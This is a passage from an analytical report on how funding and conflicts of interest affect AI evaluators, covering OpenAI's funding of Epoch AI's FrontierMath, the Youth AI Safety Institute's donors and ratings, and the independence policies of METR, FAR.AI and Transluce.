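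Secrecy also makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find. In 2024 Epoch rechecked a sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. A review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Outsiders could not have found most of these errors themselves and had to trust Epoch, so they had good reason to want to know who was paying it and who else could see the problems.

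### What the contract let Epoch say

The fullest account of the agreement is Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several potential funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. The contract let Epoch test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly.

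Epoch asked for permission to disclose its funder before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and the model's record FrontierMath score. That day Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". The sentence did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

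The public learned of OpenAI's role six weeks after the benchmark was announced, on the same day that OpenAI announced a good score on it. The delay was short, but the benchmark's reputation was forming during those weeks.

In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors published a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complaining that the funding had been kept secret. The contractor believed that most contributors had expected the problems to stay entirely private, with only Epoch running the test. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding source or OpenAI's access. He wrote, "We own this error," and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

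The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI to the contributing mathematicians, but Epoch later acknowledged that it could have told all of them that an AI company was paying. It told some of them but did not do so systematically, and was therefore responsible for many of them not knowing that any AI company was involved.

Some contributors might have chosen differently if they had known that OpenAI was the funder. As the contractor pointed out, people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would for work commissioned by OpenAI. Others may have wanted to help the public recognise dangerous AI without helping a company build more capable models.

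### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had access to their statements and solutions. In his first reply, Besiroglu mentioned an exception, a "hold-out set" that OpenAI had not seen and that Epoch could use to check the company's scores. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set.

Epoch AI then clarified that it was finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. This would stop a model from memorising Epoch's answers, although a company could still pay mathematicians to solve the problems. There is no sign that OpenAI did so. But Epoch had not finished the set when OpenAI announced o3's score in December, so it could not use the set to check that score.

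OpenAI had also promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Several people on LessWrong urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, since outsiders might have no way to check whether OpenAI kept it and developers often train on test data without noticing. A written promise would at least have given Epoch a stronger legal claim if a whistleblower later revealed a breach.

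Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further, stating publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 "at all". If true, this rules out both training on the problems and using them to choose between versions. Glazer personally thought the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. The AI critic Gary Marcus was much harsher, saying that OpenAI had to explain how it had used the problems if it wanted people to take it seriously (quoted in Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

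### The two scores for o3

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

The gap has several innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better software to help the model work through each problem. The tests also used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. The models differed too. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released o3 cheaper and more useful for everyday work, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

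The change in problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If Epoch's larger set kept all 180 and o3 failed every new one, it would still have scored about 16%. Computing power probably explains much of the rest. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch's. The company had therefore not hidden the weaker result, although the higher one made the headlines.

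Epoch's lower score is also some evidence against cheating. If the released o3 had memorised most of the solutions OpenAI held, it would have scored far above 10%. But the December version could have been different.

Epoch withheld some solutions from OpenAI, which allows a better check on later models. If access to the solutions gave OpenAI's models a large advantage, they should do noticeably better on the problems whose solutions the company has. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Tier 4, which OpenAI also funded, is a later set of 50 research-level problems, two of them public.

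| Model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Only the first row shows the pattern one would expect from leaked solutions, and its ten-point difference could easily be chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −5 to 25 points, so the comparison could miss a moderate advantage. In Tier 4, the models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, perhaps because those problems were easier. These results make large-scale memorisation by the later models unlikely, but they cannot show how OpenAI's December 2024 version of o3 got its score.

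### Ownership and access since 2025

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It has since added a conflict of interest statement to the original announcement, and its score pages carry a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, also mentions the funding.

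Later contracts had better terms. When xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no non-disclosure agreement and committed to publishing every result. Grok 4 scored 2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, partly because of technical failures on eight problems. Epoch published the score, which is stronger evidence of its editorial independence than publishing a flattering result would have been.

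In 2026 Google DeepMind paid for a test of a mathematics system, which solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers did not see the problems or watch the system at work, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Because Epoch had to enter the problems into Google's software, keeping them secret depended partly on the company not looking at them afterwards.

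Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists two more OpenAI contracts in 2026, one of them for a "FrontierMath Data Audit". It gives amounts for almost all large donations but not for any company contract. One LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the original benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Coefficient Giving granted Epoch $4.1 million in April 2024 and $22.7 million in October 2026. OpenAI probably could not have threatened Epoch's survival by leaving, but readers should not have to rely on a commenter's estimate to judge that. The page also discloses that Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a separate financial stake in the industry it measures.

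OpenAI still has privileged access to the original benchmark, but Epoch's newer one, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has no solutions to leak because it consists of questions that no mathematician has solved. Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot, and Epoch alone owns the benchmark. Programs called verifiers check proposed solutions. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the pilot announcement, Epoch promised to sell access to the verifiers on the same terms to every buyer and never exclusively. OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

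Buyers must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem about any success. The published condition does not mention failures, so the public could learn that a company's model had solved a problem without learning how many attempts it took.

Adamczewski and Bloom address that gap in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which uses 68 open problems from a public website. They gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem and reported all the scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. The problems are public and a computer checks the proofs, so a funder has no secret answers to obtain.

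### A separate clause for disclosure

Epoch had the publication right that researchers usually ask for. It could publish a poor score for an OpenAI model, and in April 2025 it published one well below the company's headline figure. But a right to publish results does not necessarily include a right to reveal who paid for them, and Epoch's contract with OpenAI did not include that second right at the start. The Aachen hospital that took EUGT's money had required both rights, as separate conditions.

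A research body therefore needs a contract clause that lets it name its sponsor at any time without asking permission. The clause should also let it disclose who owns the data and who can access it, which Epoch's December acknowledgement left out.

A sponsor may have a fair reason to keep an unreleased product secret, and a contract can protect that information without hiding who is paying. A small nonprofit may struggle to insist on such a contract by itself, which is one reason for evaluators to adopt common disclosure standards. Besiroglu concluded that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a non-negotiable part of the deal. Epoch would have had to settle that term before recruiting them, while it could still turn down the money.

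## Nonprofits financed by the AI companies they study: the Youth AI Safety Institute and Character.AI's AI Safety Lab

Unlike Epoch, the Youth AI Safety Institute named its corporate donors on the day it opened. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, launched the institute on 5 May 2026 to test the AI products that children use. Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest are among its donors.

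Six months earlier, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, had promised to found and fund an independent nonprofit called the AI Safety Lab. The Youth AI Safety Institute has since given ChatGPT the lowest rating on the institute's scale. The AI Safety Lab seems never to have opened, and Character.AI is bankrupt.

### The institute's published safeguards

*Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the institute started with an annual budget of $20 million. The institute writes safety standards, tests products against them and publishes the results, an approach it compares to crash-testing cars. At the launch, Common Sense Media (2026) promised that the institute would be "solely responsible for its standards, research, and evaluations" and have complete editorial independence. Bruce Reed, who runs Common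 Sense Media's AI work, told Hendrix that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the institute publishes.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Risk Assessments* page describes how the institute evaluates AI products. Before testing a product, researchers ask its maker for information, but they finish the evaluation whether or not the company replies. They then use the product as teenagers would, where possible through accounts registered to teenagers. The company sees the findings before publication and can point out factual errors, but it cannot approve or edit the report.

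Testing through ordinary accounts probably protects the institute more than any of its promises do. Meta could decide which data its academic partners saw, but OpenAI cannot easily stop a tester from opening a ChatGPT account. With ordinary accounts, though, testers can see that a parental alert never arrived but cannot find out why.

The institute also has an advisory board, whose conflict-of-interest policy excludes current employees and affiliates of the institute's funders and partner organisations. As announced, the policy does not exclude former employees or shareholders of those organisations, and it does not apply to the institute's staff. John Giannandrea, an adviser, used to run AI work at Apple and Google. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, is Google's former trust and safety chief, according to Free Press Journal's *Former Google Safety Chief Tom Siegel Calls For AI Development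 Slowdown*. Neither Apple nor Google is a listed donor, and the two men's experience is useful to a testing organisation, but a bias review should record such ties.

The public summary of the policy does not define "affiliates". One of the institute's partners is a laboratory at Stanford's medical school, and one of the institute's advisers, Mehran Sahami, is a computer science professor at Stanford. The institute presumably counts the laboratory as its partner and not the whole university, which would be sensible, but readers cannot tell from the summary. They also cannot tell whether an OpenAI employee counts as an affiliate of the OpenAI Foundation.

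Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, chairs the advisory board. Common Sense Media introduced him at the launch as a member of its board of directors. He can take the advisers' concerns straight to the directors, but he is not well placed to lead an independent challenge to how the organisation raises money.

The Youth AI Safety Institute lists its donors on its page *We're crash-testing AI* and acknowledges that some of them make products it tests. The page does not give amounts or mention a funding contract or outside review of the institute's own work. Outsiders cannot tell whether AI companies pay for a tenth of the budget or most of it, or whether the donors have committed money for several years or could leave after one. Critics of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World found many of its weaknesses by reading its bylaws and funding agreement, but outsiders cannot do the same for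 the institute.

### Ratings of funders and their rivals

The institute uses five risk levels: minimal, low, moderate, high and unacceptable. Its website also carries ratings that Common Sense Media issued before the institute opened.

| Product | Maker's tie to the institute | Rating | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Donor | Moderate | March 2026 |
| ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI) | The foundation that controls OpenAI is a donor | Unacceptable | October 2026 |
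| AI features in Google Search | None listed | Unacceptable | July 2026 |
| Grok (xAI) | None listed | Unacceptable | January 2026 |
| Gemini for schools (Google) | None listed | High | By May 2026 |

Claude has the best rating in the table, but Anthropic's donation is unlikely to be the main reason. Common Sense Media's *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement and Risks* (2024) had already rated Claude "minimal", Gemini "low" and the search chatbot Perplexity "high". Claude's rating then worsened by two levels, six weeks before Common Sense Media announced Anthropic's support. The 2024 result is also consistent with industrial selection, since Anthropic chose to fund an evaluator that had already rated Claude above a major rival's product.

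The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Claude* assessment praises the chatbot for offering crisis resources and for declining to act as a friend or romantic partner. But it reports that testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking in one chat could open another and get detailed information about harmful substances. It also criticises Anthropic for keeping users' conversations for five years instead of 30 days, and for dropping a promise not to train models above a certain capability level without adequate safety measures already in place.

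The moderate rating is a little hard to reconcile with the institute's current scoring table, which combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. A harm with severe consequences is rated at least "high", even if it is unlikely. Giving a suicidal teenager details of harmful substances seems to qualify. The reviewers may have used an earlier table in March, or taken into account that Claude is meant for adults and few teenagers report using it.

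The institute says its ratings reflect the judgment of its researchers and expert advisers rather than a formula. Some judgment is unavoidable when products differ this much, but it also makes a preference for a funder harder to detect. The full Claude report includes every test prompt and result, so an outside reviewer could check for such a preference by rescoring Claude under the rules the institute applied to ChatGPT.

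### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute had run a full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August, so it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes the before-and-after comparison, which covered more than 4,000 prompts.

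Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have. It fell below the institute's 95% threshold in three of five categories of severe harm. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parent's account. The institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

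*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the methods. OpenAI said that much of the testing of parental alerts took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute suggested instead that alerts depended on an account's history, because its testers received them only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Both explanations predict no alerts on a brand-new account. Testing accounts that had been linked for several days but had no such history would help distinguish between them.

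OpenAI also said its own larger dataset showed hotline information appearing more often to users under 18 during the period. That could be true even if ChatGPT still missed a quarter of the cases that warranted a referral. Outsiders cannot check the data.

OpenAI may be right about some of the alerts. Even so, the institute gave ChatGPT its harshest rating (the previous one was "high") and called for keeping a whole age group off the product, five months after naming the OpenAI Foundation as a donor. It also published only 50 days after the launch, while parents were still deciding whether to use the new mode. This is much better evidence of independence than a promise to be independent, although the foundation has not yet shown whether it will keep funding the institute.

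The institute could have disclosed the conflict more clearly. In the assessment's funding note, it acknowledges money from makers of some of the products it evaluates but does not name the OpenAI Foundation. Fried's article did not mention the donation either. Readers had to consult the separate donor list to learn that the foundation controlling OpenAI was helping to pay for the tests. Naming the foundation in the note would have been easy, and in this case it would have made the verdict more persuasive.

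### The critics' case and the institute's reply

The technology writer John Gruber (2026) wished the institute well and accepted that somebody had to pay the salaries, but he described the arrangement as "foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". He was responding to Geoffrey Fowler, a former newspaper columnist who had joined the institute as head of public engagement. Fowler had written that donors get no say over what the institute publishes, and that he had not let Jeff Bezos's ownership of *The Washington Post* affect his criticism of Amazon, which Bezos founded.

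Fowler's experience shows that a writer can criticise an owner's other business, but an owner or donor who never interferes with articles still controls the budget.

Reed answered Hendrix mostly by citing Common Sense Media's record. He said it had spent 20 years earning its independence, that companies regularly "yelled at" it over their ratings, and that the public could judge the institute by its rigour. He would have liked the government to do the work, but thought it was a hard job for government and that the current one was not inclined to do it. His argument is reasonable up to a point, since a tester with some company money may well do more for children than no tester at all, provided it can survive without that money.

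The comparison with crash tests leaves out who pays for them. The federal government and an institute financed by car insurers run the main American programmes, and insurers lose money when cars are dangerous. The Youth AI Safety Institute could move closer to that model by finding sponsors, such as health insurers, who bear some of the cost when a chatbot harms a child.

A company could benefit more from influencing the institute's standards than from influencing any one rating. The institute plans to release open-source tests that developers can run on their own models, so its corporate donors gain usable methods as well as a better reputation. They would gain more if those methods suited their products. For example, ChatGPT might have passed the crisis referral test if the threshold had been 70% instead of 95%. The institute sets thresholds for each test plan separately, using clinical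 guidance and expert advice, and may revise them. Publishing each threshold before testing begins would make it much harder to adjust one to fit a result.

Common Sense Media also funds research elsewhere. In July 2026 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, launched an initiative on AI and young people with money from a new Common Sense Media fund. The initiative's faculty director, Jonathan Zittrain, had praised the Youth AI Safety Institute in the announcement of the institute's launch. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety* does not state whether any of the money originally came from AI companies. Funding Harvard to improve safety tests is not improper, but each such grant leaves fewer experts who could review the institute without a tie to it.

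### The California ballot measure

Common Sense Media rates OpenAI's products and also negotiates with the company over legislation. The two were partners by January 2024, when they announced joint work on AI guidelines and educational materials for families. But in 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children's chatbots that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

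OpenAI and Common Sense Media then each planned their own California ballot measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. On 9 January 2026, they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages, prohibited advertising aimed at children and restricted chatbots that encourage emotional dependence.

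Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the merged measure and called it the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. But the merged version dropped some of what the group originally wanted, leaving enforcement to the state's attorney general and removing a right for families to sue, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million to get the measure onto the ballot, according to two people with knowledge of the arrangement cited in a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. That would be half the institute's annual budget, though the money was for the campaign, not for Common Sense Media's research.

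Other child safety groups objected. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that two of them said the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC argued that it would limit families' ability to sue, a more serious charge than failing to give them a new right. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

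Later that month Common Sense Media welcomed a new set of proposals in the California legislature. In its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026), its chief executive, James Steyer, praised the legislators for doing what the industry had refused to do. An organisation captured by its partner would be unlikely to speak this way. Compromise is also a normal part of lobbying, and an advocate may accept a weaker law because a stronger one would probably fail.

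A product tester has less room to compromise. If OpenAI disliked a rating, it could become less cooperative in the next negotiation over a law, and Common Sense Media's leaders would know that. There is no public evidence that the ballot agreement led to the OpenAI Foundation's donation four months later, or that either affected a rating. Reed told Hendrix that the institute would not do advocacy. That division is sensible, but the institute still operates under Common Sense Media. A firmer separation would keep anyone who negotiates with AI companies out of decisions about ratings and thresholds.

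### The OpenAI Foundation as a donor

Unlike most charitable donors, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls an AI company. When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held shares in it worth about $130 billion. The foundation was also due to receive more if OpenAI reached a valuation milestone, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The foundation planned to start by committing $25 billion to health and to technical work on making society more resilient to AI.

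At the October 2025 valuation, a 1% fall in OpenAI's share value would have cost the foundation $1.3 billion, enough to pay for the institute's work for 65 years. A bad rating from a children's charity is unlikely to cause such a fall by itself, but OpenAI has a lot to lose if parents, schools and legislators conclude that teenagers should not use ChatGPT, and the foundation would share the loss.

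The foundation also has a stake in its own reputation. One of its committees oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, so an "unacceptable" rating for ChatGPT reflects on the foundation's oversight as well as the company's engineering. A conscientious foundation would want outsiders to find the faults its own staff had missed, and could press the company to fix them. But it might instead be embarrassed and prefer to fund a friendlier tester next year. We cannot predict its response from its nonprofit status alone.

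The institute deserves some credit for listing the foundation among its "industry-related" funders rather than its philanthropic ones. The foundation could reduce the conflict by paying several years in advance, or by letting an independent body choose which testers it funds. Selling OpenAI shares to fund an endowment would also help, because a tester could then publish a report that damages OpenAI without reducing its own future income.

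### Character.AI's AI Safety Lab

Character.AI announced its lab on 29 October 2025, along with a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) described several lawsuits over harm to young users, at least one of them connected with a teenager's suicide. At the time, the US Federal Trade Commission was also examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, affected children.

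Character.AI said it would set up and fund the lab as an independent nonprofit, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The lab would develop new safety techniques for AI entertainment and share what it learned. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reported that the company planned to invite academics, policymakers and other technology firms to take part but had not disclosed how much it would spend.

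There is no public sign that the lab was ever incorporated, staffed or funded. A company registry or bankruptcy filing might still show that it existed as a legal entity, but a working lab would normally have left some public trace within a year, such as a named director, a website or a call for proposals.

The plan itself also had a weakness that money would not have fixed, because a lab devoted to making the next generation of AI entertainment safer would start by assuming that such products should exist. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Character.AI* assessment, however, concluded that nobody under 18 should use social AI companions at all, citing the emotional bonds they encourage as well as their harmful content. Even with complete freedom to publish, Character.AI's lab might never have reached that conclusion, because its remit did not include deciding whether children should use these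 products.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and said the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. It expected to complete the sale by the end of November or early December. Its statement did not mention the lab.

### When a sponsor fails

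When Character.AI made its promise, there were already signs that it might struggle to keep it. The company was reportedly on course for annual revenue of about $50 million, as eWeek noted, and it faced lawsuits of unknown cost. A lab as large as the Youth AI Safety Institute would have cost 40% of that revenue. Character.AI might have been able to afford a much smaller lab for a while, but the lab would have been among the easiest expenses to cut.

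Philip Morris International reduced its foundation's funding while it could still afford to pay. Character.AI's case is different because good intentions would not have helped much once the money ran out. In a bankruptcy, a nonprofit with a binding pledge is generally paid only after lenders whose loans are secured on the company's assets, and a nonprofit has no real claim if the funding was promised only in a press release. A buyer of the company also has little reason to take on the promise.

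Paying a nonprofit in advance protects it from most of this, but American bankruptcy law sometimes lets creditors recover gifts an insolvent company made within the previous two years. A nonprofit that relies on a struggling sponsor therefore needs other donors as well as money in the bank. Pooled AI safety funds spread this risk, unless all their donors would run short of money in the same downturn.

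Character.AI also got publicity for the lab before paying for anything. News reports on the day of the announcement presented the lab as one of the company's responses to harm suffered by children, alongside changes to the product. Nobody was responsible for checking a year later whether the lab existed. A company that wants credit for founding an independent nonprofit should first register it, appoint directors from outside the company and transfer the first few years' money, which would also give reporters something to verify.

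### PRISM and Conscium

Conscium, a commercial lab that studies the possibility of conscious AI, founded the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM) and provided its initial funding. Turner reported in *New Nonprofit PRISM Launched To Investigate AI Sentience* that PRISM was already looking for other funders when it launched.

PRISM now runs a podcast, a newsletter and expert workshops, and helps to run a fellowship and an online course for people interested in the moral status of AI. It was hiring a head of programmes in the autumn of 2026. It does not present itself as a tester of Conscium's products, so its conflict of interest is much milder than the Youth AI Safety Institute's. The most likely bias is in its choice of subject, because Conscium specialises in machine consciousness and benefits when more people take it seriously, whatever PRISM's courses conclude. PRISM's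 home page does not name Conscium, and stating there who provided its first funding would let newcomers take this possible bias into account.

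## Rules that AI safety evaluators set for themselves, and the dispute over their independence

The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from companies whose products it tests, and relies on disclosure and editorial independence to keep that money from biasing its ratings. Other nonprofits that test AI models limit or refuse company funding. Critics reply that much of the philanthropic money used instead comes from people who own shares in AI companies, so an evaluator that takes no company money can still depend on the industry's success.

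### Limits on company money

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit incorporated in 2022, also does paid consulting for AI developers, governments and other nonprofits. It takes no more than 10% of its annual revenue from for-profit AI developers, and counts money from charities acting on their behalf towards that limit. A nonprofit can usually survive losing a tenth of its income, so a developer would gain little by threatening to cancel a contract. Where practical, FAR.AI charges developers market rates to avoid subsidising them.

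The limit falls when donations fall. With $9 million a year from other sources, FAR.AI could take $1 million from developers. If the $9 million fell by half, the limit would drop to $500,000. FAR.AI therefore could not replace lost donations with company contracts when it would most want to.

FAR.AI keeps the right to publish what it learns from consulting, except for confidential information, and has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may withhold a finding if publishing it would cause a clear safety harm, for example by revealing a vulnerability before the developer has fixed it, but not to protect a company from competitive harm.

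FAR.AI's publication rule protects its own research much better than the work companies pay for, because the rule has a large exception for confidential information. FAR.AI may sign non-disclosure agreements, and it acknowledges that it often cannot comment on paid work such as tests of unreleased models. It will not sign anything that limits its freedom to comment on public models. A developer could therefore pay for a test, get a worrying result and keep it private at least until it released the model.

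METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. According to its website, METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. Foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds pay for most of its work, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small additional amount. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

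METR does accept what it describes as "significant" free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew this, donors could probably cover the cost, but only the developers can grant access to unreleased models.

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, allows more funding from AI companies than METR does but publishes more about it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, permits funding from AI developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations. It prohibits any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. Transluce must also disclose each year what share of its revenue came from developers and their employees.

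In 2025, 38% of Transluce's revenue came from unrestricted donations by employees of Anthropic (32%) and OpenAI (6%). The companies themselves gave nothing, and Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations. Under a rule that counted only companies' payments, its measured dependence on AI developers would therefore have been zero.

Even the 38% may be too low, because the policy counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave. It would leave out an early employee who left with valuable shares and donated a month later. METR's website likewise mentions employees of frontier companies but not former employees or investors.

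| | FAR.AI | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies | At most 10% of annual revenue | None | Allowed if disclosed; none in 2025 |
| Donations from the companies' employees | No limit in its consulting policy | Refused from employees of frontier companies | Allowed if disclosed; 38% of revenue in 2025 |
| Free use of models or computing | No rule in its consulting policy | Accepted | Allowed if disclosed |
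| Publication | Free, except for confidential information and clear safety harms | No company has editorial control, but companies can withhold non-public evidence | No funder has editorial control |

### METR's test for staff conflicts

Evaluators who refuse company money can still have conflicts of interest through friendships, shares or job prospects. METR's conflict-of-interest policy covers these with a test, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Whoever applies the test writes down the full details of any potential conflict among the staff on an assessment, and what those staff contributed, then judges whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

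An open-ended test can catch conflicts that nobody thought to put on a list. But METR has to guess how the outsider would react, and people in a small field may be used to things that would alarm a stranger. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

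METR could easily improve the test by showing the written details to a few people with no ties to AI and letting them answer the question.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a common standard, AEF-1, for evaluations that claim to be independent. Section 2.2 requires that the company under evaluation have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and Transluce designed its own policy to comply. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts, including any shares in the evaluator that a competitor owns. The accompanying checklist includes a question on whether any staff working on the evaluation also work for the company or a direct competitor.

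People involved in the forum pointed to AEF-1 after Bak-Coleman's first article questioned their independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) responded in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* by listing loopholes in the standard and complaining that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, although medicine has a large literature on conflicts of interest.

The most obvious loophole in the AEF-1 question is the word "simultaneously", which lets an evaluator truthfully answer "no" a week after leaving the company. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the move. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety document on the model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote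 a Transluce evaluation of the same model.

Former employees of a company are not necessarily lenient toward it, and they know where to look for faults. Hewitt's case seems more awkward than Cunningham's because Hewitt had helped assess the same model for its maker. In both cases, a line giving the dates of the earlier work would have been easy to add.

Job talks are worse, because the company may soon set the evaluator's salary. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was discussing a job there, and METR still correctly recorded "no" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's published disclosures, so the general duty to disclose revealed a conflict that the checklist question missed. But disclosure only warns readers, and METR should have taken that person off the assessment unless no one else could do the work.

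AEF-1 also does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though it requires disclosure of the competitor's shares. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would benefit from a harsh report. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let panel members with ties to a competing product join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could similarly have people outside the conflict make the final judgment.

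To illustrate the checklist's gaps on family ties, Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who co-founded it, and then starts an evaluation group. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the group. The checklist has no specific question about such ties. An honest evaluator would presumably disclose them under section 2.4's general requirement, but a dishonest one could answer every question truthfully without mentioning them.

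Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence current evaluations. This is true, but evaluators cannot solve the problem by writing better rules for themselves. A contract or law would have to limit the company's freedom to choose who gets access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leaders of the main AI developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes such arrangements as giving evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. An evaluator who has access only to the finished model cannot tell how closely the company monitors its AI agents, or what those agents have permission to do.

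The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on 18 September 2026, set out five conditions. It proposed that, to keep evaluators independent, AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. These terms would still allow a company to pay a fixed fee. The letter also proposed that companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.

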